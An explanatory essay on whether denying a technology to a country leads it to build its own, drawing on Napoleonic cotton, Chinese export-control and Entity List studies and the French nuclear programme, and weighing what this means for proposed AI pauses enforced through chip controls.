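# Does denying a technology to a country lead it to build its own? The historical evidence and what it means for an AI pause

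## What is technology denial, and why would it matter to an AI pause?

Technology denial is the refusal by states that have a technology to let another state buy it, license it or learn to make it. Western governments denied technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Nuclear suppliers have denied it to states they did not trust with a bomb. Since 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI).

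Governments usually deny a technology through export controls, which are legal rules that ban or require a licence for the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to listed buyers or countries. The US Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which firms may sell controlled goods only under licence. The research firm Rhodium Group reports in *Recursive Self-Denial* that the department added Megaspeed to this list in November 2026. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

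Critics of denial argue that a state that cannot buy a technology will build its own. This matters for AI because some researchers want governments to halt the development of more powerful systems for years or decades, and their published plans rely on keeping chips, and the means of making them, from any state that does not join. If denial reliably leads states to make their own chips, those plans would gradually weaken the control over chip supply that they depend on.

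### What a supplier can refuse

The simplest thing to refuse is the finished product. This affects the buyer immediately, but the buyer can still import the machines and make the product itself. Refusing the machines takes longer to have an effect but constrains the country more, because it must first learn to build tools it used to import. A supplier can also refuse know-how, such as licences, blueprints, training and the services of experienced engineers. Know-how is probably the hardest to withhold, because it is easier to stop a shipment at customs than to stop an engineer from changing employers.

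The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a plan for AI that combines all of these. It would deny states outside a treaty both AI chips and the specialised equipment for making them. "Do-not-assist" rules would apply to citizens of member states even when they are abroad, so a researcher who moved to a non-member country to do banned work would risk arrest.

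Refusing to rent chips to a country is in effect refusing it the finished product, because a developer can use a chip in someone else's data centre without owning it. Chinese firms rented chips this way in Southeast Asia after Washington tightened its rules in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). In November 2026 Washington announced a licence requirement for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, part of a draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares' 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would at first let outsiders rent chips under monitoring, but would allow a ban on renting later.

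### What would count as success

Much of the disagreement about technology denial comes from loose use of the word "succeeded". People may say a denied country succeeded when it built any of several different things.

An independent industry is domestic production that continues, and can improve, without supplies from the denying states. A country whose factories still depend on those states for parts or materials does not have one, even if the factories make good products.

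A capable state can produce the technology at a militarily or economically useful level, even if others produce it much better. For AI the bar is much higher, since the state must be able to train systems at or near the frontier. The frontier is the best performance that anyone in the world has reached by a given date. The lag is the time between a result at the frontier and the same result in the denied state. In marathon running, for example, the frontier is the world record, and a country whose best runner first matches the 2006 record in 2026 has a lag of twenty years.

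A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that so few firms can perform that their governments can deny other countries access to it. The best-known chokepoint in chipmaking is the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuits. Each weighs about 200 tons, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes them all. AI chip production also depends on fewer than 20 plants, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

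A country can be capable in a technology without having an independent industry to support it. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, counted three to five American companies able to make models at or near the frontier, and one in China. He said that whether China's developers stayed there depended on how many chips they could get. On that account, China could already make advanced models but lacked an independent industry to support that work.

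### The small-club premise

The small-club premise is the assumption that a pause in AI development is feasible because only a few states can build frontier systems. A treaty would then need few signatories to have an effect, and inspectors would have few places to watch. Critics of a pause also accept that few states can build these systems. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* treats a slowdown verified among a "handful of actors" as the serious proposal, but rejects it on political grounds, arguing that states tie AI to their survival and will not hold back.

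The premise depends on hardware being difficult to replicate. On the book's website, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that even technologically advanced countries would need over a decade to replicate the chip supply chain, and concludes that a halt is easier than one might expect. The page presents its ideas as first drafts, and nobody has yet been able to check the estimate.

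*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and requires approval for runs above 10²². Developers have already exceeded the proposed limit, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. The coalition would first use export controls to deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stay outside, then impose sanctions, and as a last resort actively disrupt their projects.

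Three Berkeley professors defend a different design in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (2026). Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips that run finished, approved models. The professors think such a pause could last a decade or more. It also depends on chokepoints. ASML buys its mirrors from a single supplier, the German firm Zeiss, and the professors argue that a few controls on chips, lithography machines and rare earths would do much to enforce the pause. They concede that existing stocks of chips could make the plan fail unless someone counts them thoroughly. Earlier proposals also rely on controlling hardware. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would have signatories restrict outsiders' access to high-end hardware, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation,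 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In most of these plans, China is a founding member of the club and would help enforce denial against everyone else. Yet the United States is denying China chips today, which may affect how many separate supply chains a future treaty has to cover. Some advocates of slowing down want more of this denial. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Rhodium Group reports that many in that camp argue the United States can pace itself only if controls slow China in parallel. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use the threat of throttling China to bring Beijing into a mutual deal. The objection to denial therefore has to be tested both against controls on a leading rival before any treaty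 and against a treaty's controls on the states left outside.

### The objection

The strongest form of the objection is that a state denied a technology learns to make it without its suppliers. Nobody can then take that knowledge away, and the state can sell what it makes to others the suppliers also refused. On this argument, more states end up with the technology, and the original suppliers have used up their means of controlling it.

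While imports are available, few buyers will pay more for a worse domestic product. Denial leaves those buyers with no alternative, which gives domestic makers customers and gives the government a reason to subsidise them until the product improves. This can happen even while the denial hurts the country. Experts quoted by The Korea Times expected the American rules of November 2026 to constrain Chinese developers in the short term and to strengthen Beijing's drive for its own chips. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was already training its next models on in-house chips.

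Goswami, in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, a paper for the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, makes the case for permanence: a state with working substitutes has irreversibly reduced its reliance on the old suppliers. Goswami borrows the economist James Buchanan's idea of a club good, something that members share and outsiders cannot use, such as a private swimming pool. Membership loses its value when the outsiders dig a pool of their own. Sometimes a third country digs it. After Congress tightened controls on satellite technology in 1999 to keep it from China, European makers gained, and the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005, as the US diplomat Merton reports in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. (The count begins four years before the controls did, so they cannot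 explain the whole fall.)

A pause makes the problem worse because it lets countries that are behind catch up. A country two years behind may never close the gap in a race, but it would draw level in two years if the leaders stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if the US and China both paused without global enforcement, the next closest actor would catch up "likely in a couple of years". They also cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400. This is why they want to restrict research into better algorithms as well as the scale of training. The halt they want could last for decades, and the estimate for copying the supply chain is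 "over a decade", so even a slow excluded state could finish copying it before the halt ended.

Supporters of controls on AI hardware share part of this worry. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the time left in which a few chipmakers dominate is shrinking, and may be no longer than engineers need to develop and deploy the monitoring devices a treaty would require. Their dominance could weaken for many reasons, but the objection is specifically that denial weakens it. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, which loses Chinese sales because of the controls, says this is happening in China today. Goswami makes a more qualified claim, allowing that denial works when several countries jointly hold the supply chain, the target cannot easily adapt and no alternative partner exists.

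Whether denial leads China to build its own chips could greatly affect the American lead in computing power. Rhodium Group projects that, under strict American enforcement, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2030 if China's chip production grows weakly, and 5 times as much if it grows well.

### Why a success after denial proves little

People usually support the objection with a story in which suppliers refused a state a technology and the state had it anyway some years later. Such a story may be true, but it leaves out the counterfactual, meaning what the state would have built if nobody had denied it the technology.

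Governments refuse technology to states that have the engineers, money and motive to make dangerous use of it, and these states are also the most likely to build it anyway. Even if denied states build their own more often than others, that does not show that denial caused them to, just as a higher death rate in intensive care does not show that intensive care kills patients. A state may have decided on its own programme years before the refusal, for reasons of prestige or security that would have held even if it could buy the technology freely.

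Few denials are complete, and a state can claim to be self-reliant while still getting outside help from a second supplier, smuggled parts or published research. That help can also come from the country denying the technology. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is about six to seven months behind American AI, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow American work so closely.

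Failures also drop out of the record, because a government that gives up after ten years has produced no test explosion or product launch. Suppose suppliers refuse a technology to twenty states and four build it anyway. A writer who studies only the successes will find that all four were refused. The relevant figure for a pause is the share of refused states that succeeded, four out of twenty, and even that needs to be compared with the success rate of similar states that weren't refused.

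The same caution applies to people who think denial works. In a 1986 report, the CIA estimated that Soviet semiconductors were eight to nine years behind American ones, but it judged export controls only "possibly" a factor and blamed Soviet management more. Merton, who recounts this, finds that hardly anyone has rigorously evaluated such controls in the 75 years they have been used.

No single case can show what a country would have built if it had not been denied a technology, but asking the same four questions of every case helps narrow down the answer. The questions apply to nuclear weapons as well as chips. *AI Breakout Time* points out that nuclear weapons and frontier AI each depend on one very specific material, enriched uranium for weapons and advanced chips for AI, which is why nuclear history can inform this question.

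1. Was the programme under way before the denial? If so, the refusal did not start it, though it may have brought the programme more money or closed off a cheaper route.

2. What outside help continued? A success that depended on foreign training or a second supplier is evidence of a leaky denial. It says much less about what a state can do when the denial is tight.

3. How many years passed until a working product? The answer depends on where the count begins, so the date of the refusal and the start of the programme both matter. A ten-year pause can survive a substitute that takes twenty years to build.

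4. How far from the frontier was the result? A crude atomic bomb still deters, so a state far behind the leaders may have all that it wanted. An AI developer ten years behind the leaders would pose little threat to a pause, at least until the stationary frontier let it catch up.

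## How do firms respond when a foreign supplier is cut off?

In most commercial technologies, a denied country develops its own industry only if firms decide to start one, and denial encourages them to do so in two ways. Domestic makers gain the customers who used to import. Firms also learn that foreign suppliers could cut off their remaining imports, which gives them a reason to pay for a domestic source before they need one.

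But the same firms also lose inputs such as components, machine tools, software and the help of foreign engineers. A Chinese chip designer gains customers when American chips disappear from the market, but if American design software disappears too, the designer will find it harder to serve them.

### When entry pays

A firm deciding whether to enter a market compares the profit it expects with the fixed cost, meaning what it must spend on building a plant and learning to run it before it sells anything. It enters if

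sales × reachable share × margin > fixed cost

Sales here means everything customers in the country will spend on the product over the firm's planning period. The reachable share is the part of that spending a domestic firm could realistically win. The margin is the part of the firm's revenue left after running costs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country's customers will spend $50 billion on a type of chip over ten years, and that a domestic maker would keep 20 per cent of its revenue as profit before startup costs. While buyers can import better chips, the domestic maker can win only 10 per cent of the market, so its expected profit before startup costs is 50 × 0.10 × 0.20, or $1 billion. Starting up costs $3 billion, so it doesn't enter the market.

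Now a foreign government bans the export of these chips. The share of the market the firm can reach rises to 60 per cent, with smugglers and other countries supplying the rest. Its expected profit before the fixed cost rises to $6 billion, so it enters. But if the ban also covers chipmaking tools, the firm has to develop its own, and the fixed cost might rise to $9 billion. It would then lose $3 billion by entering, and would enter only if its own government covered the loss.

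| Invented case | Reachable share | Expected profit | Fixed cost | Does the firm enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denial | 10% | $1bn | $3bn | No |
| Chips denied | 60% | $6bn | $3bn | Yes |
| Chips and tools denied | 60% | $6bn | $9bn | Only with a subsidy of $3bn |

Cutting off foreign supply can create a domestic industry or prevent one, depending on how far up the supply chain the restriction reaches. Withholding only the finished product helps domestic makers, but if the supplier also withholds the tools needed to make it, the outcome depends on how much the government is willing to pay.

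The firm also has to believe that the denial will last. Its reachable share is 60 per cent if the ban lasts, but drops back to 10 per cent if the ban ends as soon as the plant opens. With a fixed cost of $3 billion, the firm needs an expected share of at least 30 per cent, so it will enter only if it sees at least a 40 per cent chance that the ban will last (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 10 = 30). If a supplier has cut the country off several times, firms can more easily believe that a denial would last, even for products the supplier still sells.

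The size of the home market also matters a great deal. In a country with a tenth of the sales, a firm that won every customer would make $1 billion, which does not cover even the lower fixed cost. Chinese firms can cover the fixed cost from home sales in industries where firms in most other countries would also have to export.

### French cotton behind Napoleon's blockade

The best evidence that reserving the home market for domestic firms can create an industry comes from the Napoleonic Wars. Economists have long debated the infant-industry argument, which holds that a young industry needs temporary protection from foreign competitors while it learns. The argument is hard to test because governments choose which industries to protect, and may choose ones that would have succeeded anyway.

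Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, studied a case in which a government protected an industry without intending to. In 1806 Napoleon closed the Continent to all British goods to weaken Britain, not to help French cotton spinners. He disliked the spinners' dependence on imported raw cotton, so he put high tariffs on raw cotton and offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax instead.

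British inventors had mechanised cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century, and France was far behind. In 1790, France had about 900 spinning jennies (early machines that spun several threads at once) and Britain had 18,000, according to an earlier draft of the study, Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2015). When the blockade began, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

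Britain also withheld the technology itself. Until 1843 it banned the export of spinning machines and the emigration of engineers and skilled workers. The French state responded with industrial spies, subsidies and wages for at least 100 foreign machine builders, and French entrepreneurs recruited British workers. Some of the technology therefore reached France, but French spinning grew slowly for decades under the bans. The wars left the bans in place but disrupted the supply of cheap British yarn.

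Smuggling weakened the blockade too, more in the south than in the north, because British merchants lost most of their northern routes but could still smuggle goods through Spain and the Mediterranean. Juhász used ship movements reported in a London shipping newspaper to work out the cheapest route from London to each French department (administrative district) before and during the wars. She counted a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. On this measure, the average distance to London rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres, with the largest increases in the north.

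She then compared how much spinning capacity grew between 1803 and 1812 in departments where the distance had risen a lot and departments where it had risen less. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Because it compares changes, it removes the effect of any permanent advantage one region had over another. She measured capacity in spindles, the parts of a machine that twist the thread.

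Spinning capacity in the French Empire rose from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million. In 1803 the two departments with the most capacity were around Lyon, in the south. By 1812 the top two were on or near the Channel coast, where British yarn had become hardest to get, and officials in parts of the south were reporting bankruptcies. The estimated effect of longer trade routes to Britain is very large. The predicted difference in growth between a department at the 75th percentile of the increase in distance and one at the 25th is about as large as the average department's entire capacity in 1812.

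In the years for which Juhász had firm-level records, new entrants accounted for most of the growth, as the entry condition predicts. She found no similar pattern in wool spinning or leather, which were less exposed to British trade.

The effect also lasted. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. The machines wore out in about ten years, so the northern mills were not still running on blockade-era equipment. The protected regions had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

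However, the French cotton industry that grew up under the blockade was still less productive than Britain's decades later. *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument* (Pseudoerasmus, 2016), a post on an economic history blog, notes that protection continued after the blockade. France banned British textiles until 1860 and then taxed them at 20 to 30 per cent. The post quotes the economic historian Crafts, who found that French output per worker in cotton spinning in the late 1850s was about 40 per cent of Britain's, roughly the level Britain had reached in 1830. By that measure, France was more than 25 years behind Britain half a century after the blockade began. French yarn and cloth also cost about 25 per cent more than British, even though French wages were more than a third lower.

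Juhász replied that it was hard to see how France would have moved into factory production so early otherwise. I think that is a reasonable answer about whether France would have had an industry, but it doesn't change how long the lag was.

The study compares parts of France with each other, so it also cannot show how much of the northern growth replaced production at southern mills. Juhász notes that other continental countries still had much smaller cotton-spinning industries in 1850, which suggests that adoption was far from inevitable.

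Early spinning machines were also easy to copy by modern standards. A jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, and most French firms during the wars probably powered their machines by hand. The fixed cost in the entry condition was therefore low, even though Britain banned the export of its machines. The fixed cost of a modern chip plant is far higher.

In the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), Juhász herself urged caution about applying the result today, because multinational firms now move technology and people around the world easily, and countries may therefore catch up faster than France could. This applies less to a country denied a technology, since denial is meant to stop that movement.

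### The American rule of 2007

The closest modern test concerns Chinese manufacturers. In July 2006 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to restrict exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft covered 77 product categories. After public comments and a review, officials dropped 18 categories. The rule took effect in June 2007 and covered the other 59, including lathes, jet engines, lasers and optical fibre.

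American exporters now needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China. Many could not tell which Chinese customers had military ties, so they avoided any sale that might expose them to penalties.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only products in the 18 dropped categories. The data cover about 10,400 firms and run to 2013.

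The rule cut the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States by 89.5 per cent in value, relative to the comparison firms. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss.

Over the same period the affected firms raised their spending on research and development (R&D) by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues then checked these results in two ways. First they matched each affected firm with a comparison firm that had looked very similar before 2007. Then they used a synthetic comparison, which weights the comparison firms so that their combined history tracks that of the affected firms. Some of the results became weaker:

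| Outcome for affected importers | Main estimate | With matched firms | With a synthetic comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | +49.1% | No significant change | Significant increase |
| All patent applications | +41.3% | Significant increase | No significant change |
| Patents related to controlled products | +65.1% | Significant increase | Increase, significant only at the 10% level |
| Active inventors | +30.4% | Significant increase | Increase, significant only at the 10% level |

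A result is significant at the 10 per cent level if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than one time in ten. Economists usually require one in twenty. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker synthetic results to a smaller sample, which is plausible because the main method also loses precision on a similar sample. Only the increases in active inventors and in patents related to the controlled products hold up in both checks, and they barely do so in the synthetic comparison.

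The percentages also make the changes sound larger than they were. Before 2007, only 12 per cent of these firms applied for any patent in a given year, and the rule raised that share by 2.8 percentage points. The 41.3 per cent increase in applications amounts to about ten more a year per hundred firms.

Affected firms patented more in unrelated fields as well as in the controlled technologies. Liu and colleagues interpret this as broad adaptation to the loss of inputs, but something else could have been increasing these firms' patenting in general. Officials had chosen which products to drop mainly by military usefulness, so the 59 they kept were more useful to the military than the 18 they dropped. If Beijing was already subsidising militarily useful technologies, firms that used them might have patented more even without the rule.

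Some evidence counts against this explanation. The two groups had similar trends in R&D and patenting before 2007, and the results hold when the economists control for state ownership, tariffs and trade flows. But those controls would not account for a subsidy aimed at particular products.

Among domestic suppliers, meaning Chinese firms that made the controlled kinds of product and sold to the affected importers, patent applications related to those products rose by 361 per cent. The increase was from a very low base, from about two applications a year for every hundred firms to about nine.

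The suppliers' R&D spending and total patents did not change significantly, so they may have redirected work they were already doing. The tax records that link suppliers to customers also begin only in 2014, seven years after the rule, so the sample leaves out any firm that tried to supply these products and failed before then. Even so, the result fits the entry condition well, because after these firms lost a foreign competitor, they turned towards the products it used to sell.

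The importers did not clearly gain. Their sales fell by 3.4 per cent relative to the comparison firms, a result significant only at the 10 per cent level, and their capital fell by 5.7 per cent. Blanding and Wen (2026), in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, warn based on this research that export controls may backfire. The warning is fair, but the title goes further than the study supports, because the study compares groups of firms and does not measure how much the rule added to Chinese innovation as a whole.

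### Firms on the Entity List

Studies of the Entity List disagree about whether listing a firm makes it innovate more or less. The list names organisations rather than products, and Washington has used it far more since 2018, adding 411 Chinese entities between 2018 and 2022, compared with 42 between 1997 and 2010.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper, compared Chinese firms on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to them, with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. In the main estimates, which cover firms added between 2013 and 2019, listing reduced patent applications by 9.9 per cent, or by 14.0 per cent after adjusting for quality, measured by how often later patents cited each one.

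The whole decline in patenting came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Losing these partners made it harder for them to invent. Listed firms without such partners did not patent less, and on some measures they patented more. Afterwards, listed firms as a group worked less with American inventors and more with inventors from places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

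Cao and colleagues also found a smaller fall among firms in the top tenth of their industry by accumulated patents, and among firms in sectors where China was already close to the United States. A government that lists a country's leading firms may therefore be targeting the ones best able to cope.

The effects reached firms that were not on the list. Chinese firms in the same technology fields patented slightly less, and so did firms in fields that built on the listed firms' technology. But patenting rose modestly in the fields that supplied ideas to the listed firms. Liu and colleagues found something similar among the suppliers of controlled products.

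In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, Hayakawa and Yang (2025) looked at R&D spending instead of patents. They matched sanctioned companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges with similar unsanctioned ones, using data from 2015 to 2022. R&D spending did not change significantly after companies were sanctioned. Their total assets fell by about 6 per cent, but a second method did not confirm this result.

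This may explain why some earlier studies found that listing encouraged research. Several of them measured R&D as a share of a firm's assets. If a firm keeps spending 5 million on research while its assets shrink from 100 million to 94 million, that share rises from 5 to 5.3 per cent, and the firm appears to have increased its research effort.

Government subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23 per cent, with the increase concentrated among firms for which the US government normally refuses licences. Firms that still had a chance of a licence instead stockpiled what they could while it was still on sale. Both responses make sense under the entry condition, since the state helped cover costs where the denial was strictest and the other firms could still buy. Hayakawa and Yang suggest that subsidies and stockpiling may have kept research spending steady. If so, it might have fallen without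 them.

The telecommunications firm Huawei increased its R&D spending much more slowly after it was added to the list in 2019 than before. The spending rose by 70 per cent between 2015 and 2018, but by only 23 per cent between 2019 and 2022, from 131.6 billion yuan to 161.5 billion. Someone who looked only at the later increase could wrongly take it as proof that denial spurs research.

### How the findings can all be true

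These studies disagree less than they appear to, because they look at different kinds of denial and different kinds of firm. The 2007 rule cut off certain products to thousands of mostly ordinary manufacturers, few of which had ever applied for a patent. The Entity List targets firms that already patented heavily, and it disrupts their relationships with American partners as well as their purchases. An ordinary manufacturer has room to improve by starting some research, whereas a leading laboratory has more to lose when it is cut off from its American colleagues.

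How long each study followed firms also matters. Liu and colleagues could follow them for six years after the rule, while Hayakawa and Yang could follow most listed firms for only about a year. Losing a supplier affects a firm immediately, but developing a replacement takes longer. The difference in follow-up cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the firms affected by the 2007 rule were already doing more R&D within two years.

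Each of these comparisons measures the gap between firms that a control affected directly and firms that it did not. If every Chinese firm started looking for domestic suppliers because it feared being cut off next, that gap would stay the same and the comparisons would not detect the change. Hayakawa and Yang raise this possibility for their own result. This is a serious weakness in the evidence, because fear of future cut-offs is one of the main ways in which denial is supposed to build a rival industry.

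### Why patents do not measure capability

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) provides a broader measure. It matches scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with the same phrases in earlier research papers to estimate which countries produced the science behind the patents. China's share rose from 1 per cent in 2000 to 26 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 per cent. China's share was also larger than the American share in semiconductors and AI.

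The study concludes that limits on access to American science are losing their effect. Chinese inventors do draw more on Chinese research than they used to, but that trend started long before the recent controls, and the study does not test whether denial caused any of it. China trained more scientists and published more papers over those 25 years, so the shift would probably have happened anyway.

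The origin of the ideas also varies with their age. Among ideas that were more than ten years old when a patent used them, 41 per cent had first appeared in American papers and 3 per cent in Chinese ones. Among newer ideas, 12 per cent had first appeared in American papers and 46 per cent in Chinese ones. Old ideas are hard to deny to anyone because they are already in print. Also, a phrase shared by a patent and a paper does not prove that the inventor read that paper.

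Published science is only part of what a chipmaker needs, because a firm can understand how a lithography machine works and still be unable to build one.

The same problem affects every study here that counts patents. A patent gives a firm a legal claim to an invention but does not show that the firm can make the product in large numbers, at a tolerable cost and with few defects. Firms also file more or fewer patents for reasons unrelated to what they can make. Cao and colleagues note that a listed firm may apply for fewer foreign patents only because it has lost foreign customers. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patents after 2007 led to lasting technological upgrading or higher productivity.

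To judge whether denying a country a technology makes it able to build its own, it would be better to count working products, such as the chips Chinese firms have made since 2019, and compare their quality with the best in the world. Even production capacity can make a protected industry look stronger than it is. By 1812 France had well over a million spindles, but more than forty years later its spinners still produced less than half as much per worker as Britain's.

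## What did France build after the United States refused to help?

In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States refused to help France build nuclear weapons or sell it the largest computers. France tried to make its own in both cases. It tested an atomic bomb in 1960 and a hydrogen bomb in 1968. The computer company it founded in 1966 lasted ten years and never came close to displacing IBM. Because both attempts involved the same two countries in the same period, comparing them helps show when a country that is denied a technology succeeds in building its own.

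### The bomb programme came before the refusal

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, barred American officials from sharing information about nuclear weapons with any foreign country, including Britain and Canada, which had worked with the United States on the wartime bomb project.

On 18 October 1945, more than nine months before the act, General de Gaulle's government had already created the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the French atomic energy commission. France was short of coal and oil, and the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie had pressed for public investment in atomic energy, according to the Nuclear Museum. He wanted the work to stay peaceful.

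France also had scientists who had gained their knowledge before the act could restrict it. Several had spent part of the war at a British-Canadian nuclear laboratory in Montreal, where the chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt worked out how to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Plutonium is one of the two materials that can power an atomic bomb. The CEA started its first reactor in 1948, and its chemists separated small amounts of plutonium the next year.

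A bomb can be made from plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Enriching uranium takes a huge plant to separate two almost identical forms of the metal. Plutonium suited a country without help much better, because it forms inside reactors that run on ordinary uranium, which France could mine at home. In the 1950s the CEA built large reactors at Marcoule, on the Rhône, under a civil programme that would also produce enough plutonium for weapons if a government decided to build them.

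That decision came in stages. In December 1954 the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, authorised a weapons programme after meeting his cabinet. The CEA (2025) dates its first agreement with the armed forces to 1955. In 1956 American pressure forced France and Britain to abandon their invasion of Egypt during the Suez crisis, and historians often say this persuaded France to speed up the programme. In 1958 another prime minister, Félix Gaillard, ordered the CEA to be ready for a test in the first quarter of 1960. De Gaulle confirmed the order after he returned to power. The CEA exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960, on schedule.

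The McMahon Act therefore did not start the French programme. France tested its first bomb thirteen and a half years after the act, but only a little over five years after Mendès France's cabinet met. The act may have added to French doubts about the Americans, but Suez and the question of whether the United States would risk its own cities to defend Paris would have done that anyway.

### Britain, cut off by the same act

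Britain was in a better position than France when the act passed, because British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb, and it tested one on 3 October 1952, just under six years later. Britain took slightly longer than France from decision to test, although France had spent years preparing to make plutonium before it decided to build a bomb.

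In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the United States could share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Britain qualified, but France, which had not yet tested a weapon, did not. The rule gave allies an incentive to build a bomb, since doing so could end the denial, even though the policy was meant to limit the number of nuclear states.

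Britain had been struggling to make its own missiles, and in December 1962 it used the renewed cooperation to buy Polaris submarine missiles from the United States. President Kennedy offered them to France on similar terms, and de Gaulle refused within weeks. The offer was of limited use to France, which had neither the submarines nor suitable warheads, and accepting would have tied its force to NATO, the Western alliance. Still, this is the closest the French case comes to showing what France would have done with American help. De Gaulle objected to depending on the Americans, and a better offer would not have changed that. France would probably have built its own nuclear force even if the United States had been willing to sell it most of the parts.

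### What Washington sold and what it withheld

The United States withheld more than bomb designs. *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013) reports that in 1958 and 1959 it declined to transfer an inertial guidance system, which steers a missile without outside signals. In August 1963 Kennedy made any American assistance conditional on France conforming its nuclear policy to the McMahon Act and integrating into NATO.

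The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) put in writing that the United States would oppose new national nuclear forces unless their owners assigned them to NATO. Officials' reasons included quarrels with Paris over how to run the alliance. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* adds that some feared a French bomb would start an arms race in Western Europe or even a nuclear war.

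Yet the United States went on selling France nuclear fuel. Under a 1959 agreement, it supplied enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a submarine reactor. When France asked for another 63 kilograms of uranium-235, the form needed for bombs and compact reactors, Secretary of State Rusk wanted to approve the request. In late 1964 he wrote, in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, that refusing would cause the French "only minor technical inconvenience" and would make the United States look as if it was breaking its word. He read the policy as requiring officials to refuse anything that would significantly help an independent French force, and to take equal care not to refuse anything else.

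France could not buy enriched uranium for weapons, so it built a plant at Pierrelatte, on the Rhône. The plant pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The lighter uranium-235 crosses each barrier slightly faster, so each pass enriched the gas a little. Construction began in 1960, and the plant reached full production of weapons-grade uranium in 1967. It cost roughly 5 billion francs, or about $1 billion at the time.

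Pierrelatte is the strongest evidence in the French programme for the objection that denying a technology leads a country to build its own. France bought American enriched uranium for the uses Washington allowed, and built the plant to enrich uranium for weapons itself. After 1967 the United States could no longer limit the French arsenal by withholding uranium. The plant was enormously expensive for a country of France's size, and a private firm would never have paid for it, but the French state regarded the bomb as essential.

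### Why the hydrogen bomb took so long

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, uses a fission bomb to set off a second stage in which light atoms fuse, and it can be many times more powerful than an atomic bomb. Radiation from the fission bomb has to compress the second stage before the explosion blows it apart. American designers worked out how to do this in 1951 and kept it secret.

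France tested its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968. It had needed longer to get there from its first fission test than any of the other four early nuclear states. (The Soviet date below is for its first two-stage design; a simpler Soviet device with some fusion fuel exploded in 1953.)

| State | First fission test | First two-stage thermonuclear test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
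| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |

Denial does not seem to explain the French delay. China took less than a third as long as France, even though the Soviet Union had withdrawn its nuclear assistance from China by 1960 and the United States had never offered any.

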